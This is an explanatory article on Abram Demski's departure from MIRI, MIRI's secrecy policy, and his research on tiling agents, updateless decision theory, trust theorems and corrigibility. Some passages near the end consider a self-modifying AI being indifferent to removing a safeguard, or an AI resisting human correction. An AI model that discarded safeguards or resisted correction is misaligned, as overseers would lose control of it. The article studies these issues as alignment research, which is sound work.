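# Abram Demski's "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" and agent foundations after MIRI's change of strategy

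## The August 2024 post and the team that MIRI closed

Abram Demski, who researches the theory behind safe artificial intelligence, published the short post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum whose topics include the risks of advanced AI. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that has worked since about 2003 on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

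In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team, to which he belonged. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. The discussions that led to the closure, followed by his job search and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had also opened a Patreon page where supporters could pledge money for his work. He did not expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

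The post has 264 points, the highest score on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, an index of posts on Demski's main research topic. It drew 19 comments, many of them advice on fundraising. One reader pointed out that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at his top tier to make a salary, others told him to add bigger tiers, and someone promptly took a new one at $500. His technical follow-up that November got 62 points, so readers of the August post were probably interested more in the news and in Demski than in the mathematics.

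### What agent foundations is

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agency, rational choice, goals and trust are. Its researchers hope the answers will support arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. Abram Demski's profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, gives his best-known work as *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. They first released it in 2018 and revised it substantially in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page.

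*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can in principle hold all of it in mind, and never has to think of himself as part of it. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent like that. A robot in the real world, however, is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than its surroundings, so it cannot store a full model of them, and it can reason about and change itself.

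One seemingly simple question this raises is how an agent that understands its own workings figures out that it should take ten dollars and not five.

Suppose a program can take either bill and values only money. It has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the search runs long enough, the program always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

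The trouble comes from one particular sentence, *P*: "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Imagine that a proof of *P* exists. The program eventually finds it and takes the five. That makes *P* true. The first half holds because the five pays 5. The second half holds because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program does not take the ten. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the program can prove this much about itself. Now Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies. Writing $\Box P$ for "*P* is provable", it states:

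$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if one can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then one can prove *P*. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the five dollars. More computation does not help, because acting on the mistake makes the proved statement true.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not obviously help either. If an agent is certain it will not take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if it took the ten then divides zero by zero.

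The five-and-ten problem belongs to decision theory, one of four areas into which Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject. The second area covers how an agent can model a world larger than itself, and the third covers how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The fourth, which they call robust delegation, covers how an agent can build a successor more intelligent than itself and be sure that the successor will not use that intelligence against it. Demski's later research is mostly in this fourth area.

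None of this tells an engineer how to build anything, and MIRI did not claim that it did. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written mostly in the voice of Nate Soares, then its director, described the aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to discuss a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it, but later mathematicians worked it out and passed on their understanding, so a student today need not be.

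### MIRI's changes of strategy

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013, and the institute published its first research agenda on the subject the following year. In 2017 it started an engineering-heavy programme alongside this work. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for an entirely new basis for AI that would be transparent from the start. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which today's neural networks learn. The programme was attractive partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

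In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was judging the non-public work that began in 2017, though some readers at the time thought he meant agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI listed Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for describing agents among its most interesting public work of the year, and Demski listed four write-ups of his own, one of which he called "a large-ish decision theory result". MIRI continued to support agent foundations over the next two years, but only on a smaller scale.

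In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, but it did not say that research would stop. Harlan Stewart repeated in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that the institute was still supporting "various technical research programs". Demski says the discussions about his team took up much of the first half of that year, so the newsletter probably went out while the team's future was still undecided.

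MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about such work yielding much in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided against both, and thanked the team for "some stellar work over the years".

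### The research plan in the post

People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly what he had been doing rather than switch to something else, and he planned to do so. His main programme concerns "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. Demski treats this as a case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, since an agent that trusts its future self has no reason to rewrite it.

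He gave two motives. The first was to learn under what conditions an AI system will want to preserve its safety properties in its successors. The second was to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system. When a reader asked whether tiling just meant very accurate copying, Demski replied that it mostly did, but that a system might keep what matters for safety and change everything else about itself. He considered copying less difficult than trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose behaviour one cannot predict in detail.

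Beyond tiling, Demski meant to go on clarifying confused concepts, such as human values. He regards such confusion as the bottleneck for the whole field, which was essentially MIRI's position in 2018. He also remained interested in using current AI to speed up safety research. In a comment under the January 2025 announcement *Lecture Series on Tiling Agents*, someone who appears to be Demski wrote that language models handled well-established mathematics but produced phony mathematics as soon as he asked for anything innovative. The comment was about the models of early 2025, and later models have improved on them.

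### Secret and public research

The most pointed part of the post is about secrecy. In 2018, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI gave several plausible reasons, including that insights about safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation. It makes the calculation more trustworthy but never faster, so a safety theory like it should be shared with everyone as soon as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI could not tell beforehand which its discoveries would resemble, so it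 preferred to wait before sharing them, possibly for a very long time.

The worry also affected the research. Staff noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

Soares also cited the effort of explaining early results. He compared MIRI's to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait for a clearer version of MIRI's results.

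MIRI said it expected the policy to make recruiting and judging new researchers harder, reduce useful criticism from outside, and leave donors unable to see what they were paying for. It called these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up its research considerably.

Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after six years of this policy. He said that highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out, and that he found it hard to see how such work could do any good in the world. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what would happen. He added that the account of how public work would help has problems too. He also objected that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down a great deal,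 though he knew that some people at MIRI believed the opposite.

Demski still thought some worthwhile work should stay private or even highly secret. In a footnote, he explained that he roughly meant dangerous work on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and conceded that the line between capabilities and safety is hard to draw. MIRI had kept nearly all its research private for that reason. He and MIRI agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do with research whose consequences nobody can foresee.

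Both sides rely on testimony about how secrecy affects the speed of research. MIRI relied on what researchers said about working in private, and Demski on his own experience. Members of closed groups do get some feedback from each other. MIRI reported in 2020 that staff who spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside had shorter feedback cycles and changed course more readily. The failure of the 2017 programme does not settle the question, because Soares could not say whether the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory was to blame. MIRI had withheld the technical details, so outsiders were badly placed to help him find out.

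Demski's point about the missing route to impact is stronger. MIRI's rough plan in 2018 was to wait until its ideas were clear enough to hand over, or until a trustworthy project asked for them. MIRI also acknowledged that its fear of helping to advance AI capabilities matters less if powerful AI is close, because new theory would then have little chance to influence how people build it. The plan needed time, and by 2024 MIRI's leaders thought time was short. By MIRI's own reasoning, the plan was therefore much less workable, and the fear behind it mattered much less, by the time the team left.

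By 2024, much of what the field had learned about tiling was unpublished and depended on Demski, who was unemployed. In 2018 Soares had mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski wrote that the subject had many unpublished results and ideas, and that he knew of nobody else who was still working on it. Secrecy may not explain the whole backlog, since some of it came from a recent collaboration and may simply not have been written up yet.

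Since then Demski has worked largely in public, with mixed results. In January 2025 he began a weekly series of open video lectures. The first invitation covered only the first session, so *Lecture Series on Tiling Agents #2* (2025), posted a week later, gave a new link and a recording of what people had missed. Over the same months he mentored four students through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. His post *Understanding Trust* (2025) announced their public presentations that April and invited newcomers to the group's Thursday meetings, which were still open in January 2026. Two of the students became co-authors of a paper on trust that Demski had drafted in 2024, the sort of gain that MIRI had expected to give up when it chose secrecy.

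Demski recorded most of the meetings so that he could publish videos explaining the research, but he found the editing hard and the recordings went unused for months. In January 2026 he began uploading them, almost unedited, starting with two videos.

Writing suited him better. In November 2025 he attended a residency in Berkeley whose participants had to write at least 500 words a day or leave, and he published a post every day that month. Many covered subjects he had long wanted to write about, though in rougher form than he might otherwise have given them. One of the posts, *Condensation* (2025), explains Sam Eisenstat's mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, which Demski wanted to bring to more readers. He considered the month a big success but found it exhausting.

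## When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

### What trust and tiling mean

Demski wrote the paper *Understanding Trust* (March 2025) with two of his students, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. The paper divides an agent into moments, one for each decision. When an earlier moment, such as an AI system today, has the chance to change a later one, such as the same system next year, the earlier moment is the trustor and the later one the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it prefers leaving the trustee unchanged to making any modification in a given set. The choice of set matters because a trustor might refuse to delete any of the trustee's memory but choose to double it.

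A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its future self, even when it could modify itself in ways that remove them. The name comes from floor tiles, which repeat across space as the properties should repeat over time. A desirable property rarely tiles alone. If an agent keeps a safeguard only because of how it makes decisions, its decision-making has to last too, so researchers usually study a whole abstract agent design.

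The trustor and the trustee can be different agents, so tiling has four applications. Demski gave two of these as motives in his August 2024 post. He wanted AI systems to preserve their own safety properties, and he wanted people to be able to justifiably trust an AI system, which here means having no reason to want its design changed. Tiling is also a test of rationality for agents in general, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. The fourth application is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct or shut it down. Here the AI is the trustor and a human is the trustee, and an AI that trusts people in this sense doesn't want to interfere when they modify it.

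### Agents that act only on proof

Researchers first studied tiling in agents that reason by formal logic. In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing important.

Suppose this agent considers building a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. It cannot check in advance everything the successor will ever do, so it has to reason in general terms, "My successor will act only on a proof that the action is acceptable, so whatever it does will be acceptable." If $S$ stands for "this action is acceptable", that inference requires $\Box S \to S$, meaning "if there is a proof of $S$, then $S$ is true". By Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for the program choosing between five and ten dollars, the agent can prove this only where it can already prove $S$.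 It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which would remove most of the reason for building a successor. Adding $\Box S \to S$ as an axiom for every statement is worse, because the agent could then prove anything, including falsehoods.

A parent can give its successor weaker axioms, which the parent can prove consistent. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, and after finitely many generations an agent can no longer trust a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they are odd. In one of them, each agent can trust a successor as strong as itself, but it also believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

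Some researchers still work on the logical route. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that must accept chocolate when someone offers it, and must approve a successor only if that successor and all later ones will accept it too. If the program demands a proof that they all will, it cannot approve a copy of itself. Payor relaxes the standard so that a successor is good if it takes the chocolate and approves only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program then only has to prove that a proof will exist each time a new successor appears, and it approves its copy. Payor calls the solution brittle. For example, the program still rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists rather than for the safety proof itself.

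Demski has lost interest in this approach. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he offered no tiling result. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked much less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than have the system prove every action safe.

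### Updateless decision theory

For each action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Such an agent avoids the Löb obstacle, but it can still have a reason to rewrite itself.

The standard example is from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10. (Nesov's stakes were $100 and $10,000, with heads and tails swapped.)

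Paying now is a pure loss. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-\$10)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$100=\$45$$

on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The two most common decision theories both refuse. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for, and once the coin has landed heads neither finds anything to gain by paying. Yet an agent following either theory would have agreed to pay if someone had asked it beforehand. As the introductory page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, an AI system with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

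Wei Dai removed the incentive with updateless decision theory (UDT), which he first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that follows UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. It therefore pays Omega, and it would carry out a costly threat if committing to the threat in advance had been worthwhile, so it needs no contract to bind itself.

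Readers of Nesov's post objected that one could just as easily invent a being that rewards refusal. Suppose this being gives $100 to anyone who would refuse Omega, and you expect to meet it with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is worth $45(1-p)$ dollars on average and refusing is worth $100p$, so you should pay only if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 31%. The objection doesn't refute UDT, but it shows that UDT's recommendations depend heavily on the agent's prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything.

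Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a\in A_o} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, including its memories, and $A_o$ is the set of actions then open to it. The agent's policy, $\pi^*$, assigns an action to every observation. $E_p(u\mid\ldots)$ is the expected utility according to the prior $p$, and "arg max" gives the option with the highest value. The rule is updateless because the agent keeps using $p$ after seeing $o$. When Omega asks for the money, paying scores 45 and refusing scores 0.

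### The two buttons

Dai had assumed that if an agent chose each response well, the best overall policy would follow, because different instances of the same algorithm reason alike. In a 2010 post, which *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* quotes, he reported an apparent counterexample.

*Understanding Trust* gives a simple example of the same problem. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows the payoffs throughout. It should press green twice, but UDT 1.0 may press red, depending on what it expects its other choice to be.

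The paper gives no probabilities for this game, but suppose, as an illustration, that the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to its other choice being red, whichever button it presses now. Then green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it has the same belief at both choices, it presses red twice and gets $5. Its belief that it would press red was correct only because it acted on that belief, much as the program in the five-and-ten problem made its own proof true. The agent falls into this trap whenever it puts the probability of red above two thirds.

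Suppose the agent has one more option at the first choice. It can press green and rewrite itself so that it must press green the second time. This option is worth $10 and the best ordinary action is worth $4, so the agent wants to rewrite itself.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once from the set $\Pi$ of all policies:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

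It compares "green, green" with the three alternatives and presses green twice. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure. Before looking at any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It keeps the best mapping and from then on only looks up outputs in it.

### A short theorem for UDT 1.1

UDT's inventors and users had long expected it to tile, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport knew of no published theorem showing that it does. They give several such theorems, which they call mathematical sketches.

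All of them need some assumption that the environment is fair, since otherwise it could punish agents for staying as they are. Punishing an agent for walking east would be fair, because it can walk in another direction, but punishing it for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair.

The formal argument pairs every self-modifying action with a pretence that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron can also make the same movements and alter nothing. For any policy $\pi$ that includes self-modification, the effective policy, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$, replaces each self-modifying action with its pretence and directly includes the behaviour that the action would have forced. It behaves in the same way as $\pi$ without any self-modification. The argument requires the assumption that this procedure always ends in a single answer,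 which excludes modifications that undo one another in an endless loop.

Their fairness assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Let $\pi_m$ be any self-modifying policy. Since $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$ contains no self-modification, applying $\mathrm{eff}$ to it changes nothing, so $\pi_m$ and $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$ have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they also have the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every ordinary one, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

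The proof is correct, but it shows little about trust because one calculation produces the entire policy, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. The proof therefore fails the Vingean principle, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that a result about trust hold even when the trustor cannot predict the trustee's particular actions. No realistic agent could settle all its responses in advance. Demski makes the same complaint in *Seeking Collaborators* about reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI tool. They let agents that use probabilities reason about themselves, but only by letting them look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own.

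### The main theorem for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each response while still uncertain about the others. It also has the button problem, so a theorem about it must exclude such cases. Demski and his co-authors first assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. A tiling theorem follows quickly, but they are unhappy with it because the agent trusts itself only because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

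Theorem 3, their main result, makes the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose that on seeing $o$ the agent can take a self-modifying action $m$, which forces it to respond to some other observation $o'$ with the action $b$. Let $\hat m$ be the pretence that goes with $m$. Write $V(x,y)$ for the agent's expected utility if it responds to $o$ with $x$ and to $o'$ with $y$, and $V(x)$ if only its response to $o$ is specified. With $x$ ranging over ordinary actions, the proof is a chain:

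$$V(m)=V(\hat m,b)\le\max_x V(x,b)\le\max_{x,y}V(x,y)\le\max_x V(x,y_{\text{pair}})=\max_x V(x,y_{\text{alone}})=\max_x V(x)$$

The two labelled terms describe responses to $o'$, and the agent need not know which actions they refer to. The term $y_{\text{pair}}$ means "whichever response belongs to the best pair of responses", and $y_{\text{alone}}$ means "whichever response looks best by itself".

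The opening equality uses two assumptions. Under Limited Self-Modification, a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, different from the one it is currently responding to, and cannot force a further self-modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, modifying yourself to do $b$ is worth the same as pretending to modify yourself when you were going to do $b$ anyway. In the button game, pressing green and rewiring for green is worth $10, the same as pressing green twice.

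The next two steps need no assumptions. The pretence $\hat m$ is an ordinary action, so the best ordinary action is worth at least as much. Likewise, $b$ is one response to $o'$, so choosing the best response cannot lower the value.

So far, the agent has valued the best pair of actions as if it knew what they were. The next assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the agent values the description "whichever response belongs to the best pair" at least as highly. The proof begins to respect the Vingean principle here, because the agent no longer needs to know what its other response will be.

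Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain that the response to $o'$ that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair, which lets the agent swap one description for the other. The button game violates this assumption. Green belongs to the best pair, but with the belief of 0.8 in red, red looks best by itself. The theorem would be false without the assumption, since the agent in that game does gain by rewriting itself.

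The last assumption, Knowledge of Decision Procedure, is that the agent is certain it chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule. It therefore already believes that its response to $o'$ will be the one that looks best when considered on its own. Conditioning on this changes nothing, so the condition can be dropped, which leaves the value of the best ordinary action. No self-modifying action is worth more, so the agent never strictly prefers one.

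This improves on the UDT 1.1 theorem. The agent trusts its other decisions because it knows how it makes them, without having worked out what they are. Still, the result moves the coordination problem into the agent's beliefs more than it solves it. It is not obvious how often a real agent, with thousands of interdependent decisions, would satisfy Action Coordination.

### How far the theorem reaches

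The theorem excludes a strict preference for self-modification, but it allows ties. Fine-Grained Fairness makes some ties inevitable, since modifying yourself to do what you would have done anyway is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify yourself. Those ties are harmless, but others might not be. If an agent's utility does not depend on some safeguard, the agent may be indifferent to removing it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the safeguard to stay.

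Limited Self-Modification is a severe assumption, because an AI system that rewrote its own code would probably change many of its responses at once. Demski and his co-authors expect to weaken it considerably, though not entirely. A learning agent can never find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. Their framework also assumes that every self-modification always works. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski's later paper *Communication & Trust* drops this last assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

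Faith in Joint Argmax is also a demanding assumption. The original paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and acknowledges that this almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent may not know its future choice, but its estimate of that choice's value must be at least as high as if it did. A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the requirement. If the agent undervalues the unknown choice by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than $\varepsilon$. The error does not grow because the assumption enters the chain only once.

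In the proof, the agent also forms expectations about its own expectations, which easily leads to paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others proposed a consistent way to do this, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski hopes to replace their method with logical induction, a model of a reasoner with limited computing time.

Finally, the proof works for any utility function, so it doesn't show that the goals an agent preserves are good. An agent that wanted to harm people and met the five assumptions would have just as little reason to rewrite itself.

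## Extending the results to limited reasoners and to human trust in AI

Unlike people and computers, the agents in Demski's theorems have consistent beliefs and effectively unlimited time to think. Much of his other work is about how a limited reasoner could trust itself and, more recently, how people could trust an AI system that reasons better than they do.

### Beliefs that are hard to exploit

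Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still be unsure whether a 50-digit number is prime, because she has not had time to check. Demski calls this computational uncertainty. It cannot be represented in standard probability theory, which gives every mathematical truth a probability of one.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if your beliefs break them, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that together are certain to lose you money. *Understanding Trust* points out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. A bookmaker who knows more can take money from anyone, however rational. But it is unclear what "knowing as much" means when thinking takes time. A bookmaker with a faster computer may start from the same axioms as you and still know whether a number is prime before you do.

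Logical induction, which MIRI researchers led by Garrabrant published in 2016, requires only that a reasoner not be *easy* to exploit. It works like a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and its price each day is the probability that the reasoner, called an inductor, gives to the sentence. The inductor must set its prices so that no reasonably fast trading program (formally, one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The inductor may repeat a mistake many times, but not forever if a fast program could exploit it.

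The guarantee is about the long run, and an inductor's beliefs on the first day can be almost anything. That does little harm to an agent that drops its early beliefs as it learns, but an updateless agent keeps using its prior. If that prior is an inductor's first-day beliefs, the agent is bound by commitments it made before it had done much thinking. Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out a related problem, which is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities.

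### A coin with practice flips

An updateless agent should sometimes act as if it had updated, and *Understanding Trust* uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega lets you watch some practice flips before the flip that counts. As before, heads may cost you $10 and tails may win you $100.

Suppose Omega considers only what you would do after the practice flips you actually saw. Let $h$ be the probability of heads given those flips. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying after them is worth

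$$100(1-h)-10h=100-110h$$

dollars on average, so you should pay if $h$ is below 10/11, or about 91%. With every bias equally likely, $k$ heads in $n$ practice flips make the probability of heads next time $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After eight heads out of eight it is 9/10, and you should pay. Nine out of nine gives exactly 10/11, which makes you indifferent. After ten out of ten, paying would lose about 83 cents on average, so you should refuse.

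Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the practice flips you might have seen. On tails, it gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall probability of paying. Take any sequence of practice flips, and let $q$ be the probability that it comes up. A policy of paying after that sequence costs at most $10q$ dollars on average. It also raises Omega's chance of giving you the prize by $q$, whichever sequence you see. The final flip lands tails half the time overall, so the increase is worth $\tfrac12\times100q=50q$ dollars. You should therefore pay even after a thousand heads in a row.

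The agent uses the same rule and the same prior in both games. The difference is in how far the consequences of its choice spread. If $\phi$ is the statement "I pay after ten heads", the agent's expected utility is a sum over all the sequences $o$ it might see:

$$E_p(u\mid\phi)=\sum_o p(o\mid\phi)\,E_p(u\mid\phi,o)$$

If Omega considers only the flips the agent saw, $\phi$ affects only the term for ten heads, so the agent decides as if it had learned from the flips. But $\phi$ affects every term when Omega averages, which gives the agent good reason to ignore what it saw.

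Demski and his co-authors want computational uncertainty to work the same way. An agent with terrible early beliefs would then use the results of its later thinking unless it had a specific reason not to, so its poor prior would do much less harm. They do not yet know how to guarantee this, partly because it isn't obvious what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

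They propose treating the agent's entire current list of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But a sentence that lists all the probabilities an inductor holds on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to by then. The inductor therefore has no sensible beliefs about what it will believe later, and UDT needs those beliefs to weigh the agent's possible situations against one another.

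Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which *Understanding Trust* sketches in an appendix, supplies them. It keeps an inductor's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and chooses the prices of long sentences so that each day's change of mind amounts to learning one fact, the new price list. The key requirement is

$$P_{n-1}(\phi)=\sum_Q P_{n-1}(Q_n=Q)\,Q[\phi]$$

Here $P_{n-1}(\phi)$ is the agent's probability for a sentence $\phi$ on day $n-1$, $Q_n=Q$ means that the next day's price list will be $Q$, and $Q[\phi]$ is the price of $\phi$ on that list. In words, today's belief is the average of the beliefs the agent might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

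The requirement is too weak alone. An agent that is certain its beliefs will never change also satisfies it, even though it gave zero probability to any change of mind it later has. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that some further conditions would help. One is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. Another, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes something of every number should believe it of each particular number, even when the sentence stating it is very long.

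Little of this has been proved yet. The 2016 work showed that inductors exist and have many good properties, and Eisenstat's construction builds on it. In 2023 Demski and Soto found a version of UDT for inductors, but it was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Demski has also mentioned a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction. It is still a conjecture that UDT 1.0 can be adapted to limited reasoners and that it would then tile.

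One attempt to close the gap has come from outside. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, posted on the website of a mathematics PhD student who gives only the name Ed, bounds the effect of small errors in an agent's estimates. It also claims that the errors shrink to zero as the agent learns, but the proof of this is incomplete for agents that don't deliberately keep experimenting. The proof requires certain errors to vanish for every action the agent might consider, while the lemma behind this step covers only events that keep a positive probability in the long run. Once an agent has settled on the best action, the others have probability zero. The bound on the effect of small errors does not depend on this step.

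### From self-trust to human values

In the research agenda he published in late 2024, Demski conceded that even a complete theory of limited self-trust might not tell people when to trust an AI system. He thought researchers could entirely solve computational uncertainty and still have results that mostly concerned AI systems whose values someone had already specified. The rest of the agenda therefore removes simplifying assumptions about values, and it consists more of research directions than of results.

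In assistance games, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI system starts out unsure of a person's values and learns them from her. The usual model assumes that she knows her own values, but people often don't know what they want, and Demski wants to drop that assumption. An ordinary updateless agent acts on a prior it knows. He proposes an "open-minded" one that can also defer to a prior, or to values, that it has yet to discover. If such an AI simply wanted to do what people would want in its situation, it could follow their wishes even where those wishes were irrational according to some theory. He suspected that this would clearly solve the problem of corrigibility, but he had not proved it.

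He also wanted to know how an AI's caution could last. Because any goal people write down is probably an imperfect stand-in for what they want, one proposal is to build AI systems that pursue their goals only moderately hard. An AI that judged itself purely by the written goal would have a reason to remove that restraint, so the restraint has to tile too.

The problem is harder when an AI serves several people. Andrew Critch had studied an AI that acts for people with different beliefs and values, and shown that it can reach outcomes where nobody could gain without someone else losing. This is a weak standard, because giving everything to one person can meet it. Demski wanted to add fairness and ensure that no one involved would regard the outcome as a catastrophe. He also worried about how much people could gain by misrepresenting their values.

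Critch's model assumes that everyone, including the AI, describes the world using the same concepts. Demski wanted to drop this assumption too, but called his ideas about it "rather murky and speculative".

Finally, several powerful AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. In game theory, situations that allow stable cooperation usually also allow stable outcomes in which nobody gets what they want. Demski hoped that a result by Payor, related to Löb's theorem, would make cooperation more robust. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that intelligence alone may not be enough for cooperation, because smarter agents find better ways to coordinate but also cleverer ways to cheat for a bigger share.

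One reader of the agenda suggested an easier target, a system whose learning algorithm stays fixed while what it learns becomes very powerful. The reader thought today's deep learning fits this description. Demski replied that until people understand the algorithm, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. If he is right, keeping the algorithm fixed does not remove the tiling problem.

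### Which decision problems are fair tests

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), was modestly more realistic because it let any action disrupt the agent's computation. For example, a real robot could damage its circuits just by going out in the rain.

While planning another tiling theorem, Demski kept thinking about friends who were unconvinced by UDT. In his essay *Coherent Care* (February 2026), he addresses them by asking when a decision problem is a fair test of a decision theory.

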